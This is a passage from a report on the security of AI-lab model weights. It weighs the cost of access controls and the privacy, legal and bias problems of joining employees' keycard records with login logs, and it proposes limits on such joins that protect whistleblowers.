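Many of these controls slow down work on the models. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and for interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, needs full access to the weights. Under RAND's level 3 rules, researchers would have to rewrite those tools or do their work in the closed room.

Approvals also take time. If an approver spends five minutes on each of 2,000 reads a month, the total is about 167 hours, roughly one full-time job. Waiting for approval can take longer than the review itself. At level 4, RAND suggests at least 24 hours between proposing and approving a change to the code that gives access to the weights, so five changes that each depend on the one before would take at least five days.

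Protecting insights is even more disruptive, because it restricts conversations as well as files. At the top level described by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, staff could not work on algorithmic insights remotely or belong to more than one of the most sensitive projects, and some might have to live on site. Thiergart thought that separating information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce productivity too much. The workshop's experts mostly agreed that strong protection was necessary and expensive, but disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets justified the expense.

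However, the cheapest controls help considerably to identify the thief. Hardware login keys and logs of who read the weights belong to RAND's first two levels, on which its experts largely agreed. Adding job numbers and file versions to those logs should cost little, and in the earlier example that information reduced 300 suspects to six without any changes to rooms or seating.

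## What does the monitoring cost employees, and what limits does the law set?

To find one thief among 300 employees, a company has to keep records on the other 299 too. They lose some privacy when the company logs their door entries and file reads, and a lot more when it combines the two sets of records.

### What the records reveal about honest staff

Six months of door entries joined to login records can reveal a good deal about an employee that a single entry would not. If an engineer leaves at 15:00 every Tuesday and logs back in at 16:30, a manager might guess that the engineer is having medical treatment. If the same six cards open a small, unbooked meeting room every Thursday evening, the cardholders may be organising a union. If someone opens an internal safety report just before going out for lunch, and a newspaper or regulator has the contents two days later, the company may think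 that person was the source.

These guesses can be wrong. The Tuesday appointment might be a piano lesson. But the engineer can't correct a guess that nobody has mentioned.

*Data protection and monitoring workers*, guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator (the ICO), gives extra protection to information about health and union membership, and to biometric data that identifies people. In one of its examples, a bank monitors all email traffic to prevent fraud and protect commercial secrets. The bank needs an additional legal justification because it may capture messages to union representatives and occupational-health staff, even though it isn't looking for them.

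In a survey commissioned by the ICO (2023), 19% of people believed an employer had monitored them. The true share is probably much higher, because the ICO counts access-control technology as monitoring and many workplaces have it.

### Rules in California, the UK and the EU

None of these places has a general ban on combining the records. The rules mostly concern what the employer tells staff, what it uses the data for and how long it keeps the data.

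In California the main statute is the California Consumer Privacy Act, which despite its name has covered employees' data since January 2023. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation sets broad principles, and national regulators and national labour laws provide much of the detail. France's regulator is unusually specific about door records.

| | California | UK | France |
|---|---|---|---|
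| Notice | At or before collection | Before monitoring starts, with rare exceptions | To each employee, including the purposes and who receives the data |
| Purpose | Use must be proportionate to a disclosed purpose | Employer must document the purpose | Employer must state the purpose |
| Keeping door logs | No fixed period, but no longer than reasonably necessary | No fixed period, but the employer must justify its choice | Three months recommended for ordinary cards |
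| Consulting staff | Not required by the privacy act | Employer should seek workers' views unless it has a good reason not to | Employer must inform or consult staff representatives before deciding to install the system |

The French entries on notice and consultation come from a leaflet by the regulator, CNIL (2018).

UK employers can't usually rely on consent to justify monitoring, because few workers feel free to refuse. They are more likely to rely on "legitimate interests". Under the ICO's three tests, the employer needs a legitimate purpose, the monitoring must be necessary for it, and the workers' interests must not override it. The ICO also expects an impact assessment beforehand, and requires one when the risk to workers is high.

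A developer that reuses old data could easily break the rules limiting data to the purpose it was collected for. The ICO gives the example of an employer that records which office network sockets people use, to check that there are enough desks. The employer can't use the same data to measure performance without a new legal basis and a new assessment of whether this is necessary and proportionate. In Switzerland, outside the EU, the Cour de justice de Genève's *A/1536/2024* (2024) concerned an employer that used electronic-key logs to check when an employee arrived. The IT policy didn't mention those logs, and the court found that the employer should have chosen a less intrusive method.

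A developer that wants to use door records to investigate theft should tell its staff in advance and let them challenge the results. The ICO warns that monitoring data can be misleading if a computer resets to the wrong time zone, an error investigators have to check for anyway.

Secret monitoring is harder to justify. The ICO would allow it only in exceptional cases, such as suspected crime, and only with senior approval, a narrow target and the shortest possible period. The camera that OpenAI added after finding the recorder had a narrow target, since it covered one room where someone had already hidden a device.

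### Retention against slow theft

CNIL's *Les durées de conservation des données à caractère personnel* (2026) recommends keeping ordinary door logs for three months and security logs for six months to a year. It sets six months for logs from biometric readers and one month for video, and notes that a few days of video are usually enough.

The CIA investigation needed door records from much further back than three months. Google would still have had its footage of the first scan of Linwei Ding's badge under a one-month limit on keeping video, with less than a week to spare, but not under a limit of a few days.

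CNIL allows an exception once an employer has detected an incident. The employer can extract the relevant video or security logs, record that it has done so, and keep the extract separately until any disciplinary or court proceedings end. This works well for a theft the company discovers quickly, but it can't recover records the company deleted before anyone suspected a theft.

### Finding a whistleblower with the same records

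The calculation that narrows a list of suspected thieves works equally well on people who report safety concerns. Suppose someone sends a company an anonymous report from an office computer between 19:20 and 19:40, when the door records show 40 of the 300 authorised people on the floor. The report quotes a document that only 25 of the 300 have opened. If being on the floor and having opened the document are independent, about three people other than the author would meet both conditions by chance. Each of the four or so people on the list would then have about a 23% chance of being the author.

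An investigator couldn't accuse anyone of theft on that evidence, but a vindictive manager doesn't need proof to quietly leave all four out of the next round of promotions. Joining the records can therefore harm whistleblowers more than its weakness as evidence might suggest.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, forbids a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act's safety and transparency rules (text on FindLaw). The employee must have reasonable cause for the belief and must report to someone on the act's list, which includes the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, and a covered colleague with the power to investigate, but not journalists.

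Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to their punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. A judge can order a temporary halt to the retaliation and must consider whether other employees would otherwise be afraid to speak.

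Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies several gaps:

- Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it is unclear how many people that includes.
- Contractors are generally excluded, although developers often use them for safety testing.
- A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
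- The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, although the employee can also sue for damages.

The institute also points out that an employee can use the anonymous channel in good faith, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone who is sincere but has weak evidence could therefore lose their anonymity through the join and have no claim under this part of the law. The section forbids retaliation but doesn't expressly forbid a company from trying to work out who wrote a report. A court might decide that a channel isn't anonymous if the security team can unmask its users, but it would be better for the company itself to rule out unmasking.

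The law also covers only developers that have trained a model using a very large amount of computing power. By the institute's count, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known developers covered in January 2026, and only OpenAI was large enough to need the anonymous channel.

Staff are sometimes entitled to report a theft of weights. Under California law, a theft that causes injury or loss of property counts as a critical safety incident, which the developer must report to the state within 15 days. State law also protects any employee who tells the authorities that the company failed to do so, and the security analysts who investigate thefts may be among the first to know.

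### Sherry Chen and the dam database

In 2014 American prosecutors charged Sherry Chen, a hydrologist who forecast floods on the Ohio River for the National Weather Service, partly on the basis of accurate login records that investigators had misread. On a visit to Beijing in 2012, Chen met a former classmate who had become a vice minister for water resources. He asked how the United States paid for dam repairs and how much water it had in total. Back at work, Chen looked for public information to send him and asked an official at the US Army Corps of Engineers for help. The official worried that a foreign interest was collecting sensitive material and e-mailed a security officer, which started the case.

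The logs showed that Chen had entered a restricted part of the National Inventory of Dams that same month, with a colleague's username, and downloaded files. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Xiafen Chen v. Department of Commerce* (2018), a ruling on her later dismissal, sets the department's reading of these records against the evidence:

| Record | The department's reading | The judge's finding |
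|---|---|---|
| Login with a colleague's username | Chen had asked for his personal password | The office shared the password and kept it in a binder |
| Eleven-minute session on May 10 | Chen had no work reason to be there | The colleague was sitting beside her, showing her how the database worked |
| Sixteen-minute session on May 15 | The same | She was retracing the colleague's steps to look for data for her river model |

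Both sessions produced the same file, which covered dams in Ohio and so could not have been used to answer the vice minister's question about the national total. Chen told him in an e-mail that the database was only for government users.

Investigators misjudged Chen's purpose. They knew that she had received a request from China and had used the database days later, and they wrongly concluded that she had used it because of the request. The agent who questioned her for about seven hours also failed to distinguish the public website, which she had searched for the vice minister at lunchtime, from the restricted database she opened that afternoon, so her truthful answers about the website looked like lies about the database.

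Colleagues' answers about the password would have cleared up much of this. Agents interviewed the colleague who had shared it, but decided that what he told them wasn't material and left it out of the file.

Prosecutors dropped all the charges in March 2015. The department then brought four charges of its own and dismissed Chen in 2016. The judge upheld only one, which concerned her promise not to tell anyone that she was sending non-confidential data to a former colleague. That charge had nothing to do with the database, and the judge reduced the penalty to a 15-day suspension. The judge agreed with Chen that she was the victim of a "gross injustice". The department planned to appeal, according to Government Executive's *Merit Board Judge Reinstates Commerce Scientist Accused of Spying* (2018). In 2022 it settled for $550,000, and the government added an annuity valued at $1.25 million over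 ten years, according to the ACLU, a civil-liberties group.

### Does suspicion fall unevenly by national origin?

The official who reported Chen described her as a US citizen "but a Chinese national", although Chen had been an American citizen since 1997. The judge found the official's security concern unreasonable but sincere, and concluded that neither the report nor the dismissal resulted from discrimination.

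In 2021, however, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Misconduct at the Commerce Department's Investigations and Threat Management Service* reported whistleblowers' claims that the unit that investigated Chen used racial profiling to open cases and disproportionately targeted employees of Chinese ancestry. A fuller staff report found that the unit had "broadly targeted" divisions with comparatively many Asian-American employees, according to Axios' *Commerce unit went "rogue" with race-based investigations, Senate report says*. That September, the department announced it would close the unit (Axios, 2021).

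This doesn't necessarily contradict the judge, who ruled on the reasons for one dismissal. It is serious evidence of bias in that unit, but it comes from insiders' accounts and documents, not from a comparison of how often people of different origins were investigated for similar conduct. It also can't show whether AI developers have the same problem.

Checking one group of employees more than others can produce evidence that seems to justify the extra checks. Suppose a company has 3,000 staff, of whom 600 were born in China, and each year 5% of people in every group have an innocent mismatch between their door and login records. If the security team checks all 600 and only one in ten of the others, it will find 30 mismatches among the Chinese-born staff and 12 among everyone else. Chinese-born staff, who are 20% of the workforce, would then account for 71% of the suspicious cases, even though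 mismatches are equally common in both groups.

### What a court needs

A party that wants an American federal court to admit a door log must first authenticate it by producing enough evidence for a jury to find that the log is what the party claims. A witness might explain how the door controller creates entries and how someone exported them. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a qualified person's written certificate can often replace that witness. Someone also has to explain the entries in terms jurors can follow, as the questions at Joshua Schulte's first trial showed.

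The chain of custody is the record of who held the evidence between collection and trial. An investigator should export the raw door and login data before correcting any clocks or names, then calculate the file's hash, a short code that anyone can recalculate later to check that the file hasn't changed. The investigator should join the door and login records on a copy, and keep the card table and clock corrections with it so that the defence can repeat every step.

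American prosecutors must also disclose important evidence that favours the defendant. In a case that relies on matching keycard records to system logs, this could include the presence of 39 other people on the floor, how often staff hold doors for one another, and searches that pointed to someone else. If the company gives the police only the suspect's entries, the defence may be unable to find any of this. In Chen's appeal, which was not a criminal trial, the department handed over about 200 pages one day after the deadline for pre-hearing submissions. The pages included sworn statements from colleagues about the shared password, and her lawyer had learned of these statements only by chance.

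Courts may reject evidence that an employer gathered by breaking privacy rules. France's highest court for employment disputes, the Cour de cassation (2023), requires judges to ask whether the employer had concrete reasons for the unlawful monitoring, whether it could have got the same result with more respect for the employee's private life, and whether the intrusion was proportionate. In another case before the court that day, a lower court had rejected door-badge data because monitoring staff activity was not the system's declared purpose. The employer argued to the Cour de cassation that unlawfully obtained evidence isn't automatically inadmissible.

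### When to allow the join

The security case for combining keycard records with system logs is strong when someone has just stolen something valuable, because the records may soon disappear and can clear an honest engineer whose login somebody else used. The main privacy objection is that nearly everything the combined records show is about people who did nothing wrong.

These two cases conflict less than they seem to, because the join is most useful when it covers few people and a short period. When an authorised person copies the weights at midday, door records barely narrow the list of suspects. The join would then be hard to justify as necessary under the ICO's test, especially if the company has a log of who read the stolen version.

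A company can require a defined event, such as an unapproved copy of the weights or a missing drive, before anyone combines keycard records with system logs. Combining twenty minutes of records for 300 people examines 100 person-hours, while doing so for 3,000 staff all year examines about six million working hours and mostly produces false alarms. Under this rule, the company would give up automatic warnings like Google's, which flag a badge and a login used in different places. It could keep that one warning for accounts that can read the weights, and hide the employee's name until someone outside the security team has reviewed the alert.

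That second person should approve every other join too. The request should specify the act, the time window and the whole group to search, so that nobody can look up one distrusted employee alone. A safety report should never count as a triggering event. A newspaper article is harder to judge because it might be based on stolen designs or on an employee's safety concern. The approver should decide which before anyone sees names.

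Deleting records after a short time limits what a curious manager can find, and the company can still preserve the relevant ones as soon as an event occurs. Short retention does lose useful evidence of slow thefts, but keeping the log of new jobs and changed permissions for longer would recover some of it, with far less intrusion than keeping all the records longer.

The company should also log and audit searches of its keycard records and system logs. CNIL (2021) recommends limiting log access to people who are specifically authorised because they strictly need it, and warns that large stores of logs can attract attackers or misuse. Recording why each search began would also help a company that disciplined someone for theft to show a court that it was not punishing them for speaking up.

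An auditor could start with the searches that have no matching event. Suppose there are 12 in a year, and 30 of the company's 3,000 staff have openly raised safety concerns. If the searches were random, an average of 0.12 of them would involve one of those 30 people. If five did, the auditor should ask the security team to explain each one.
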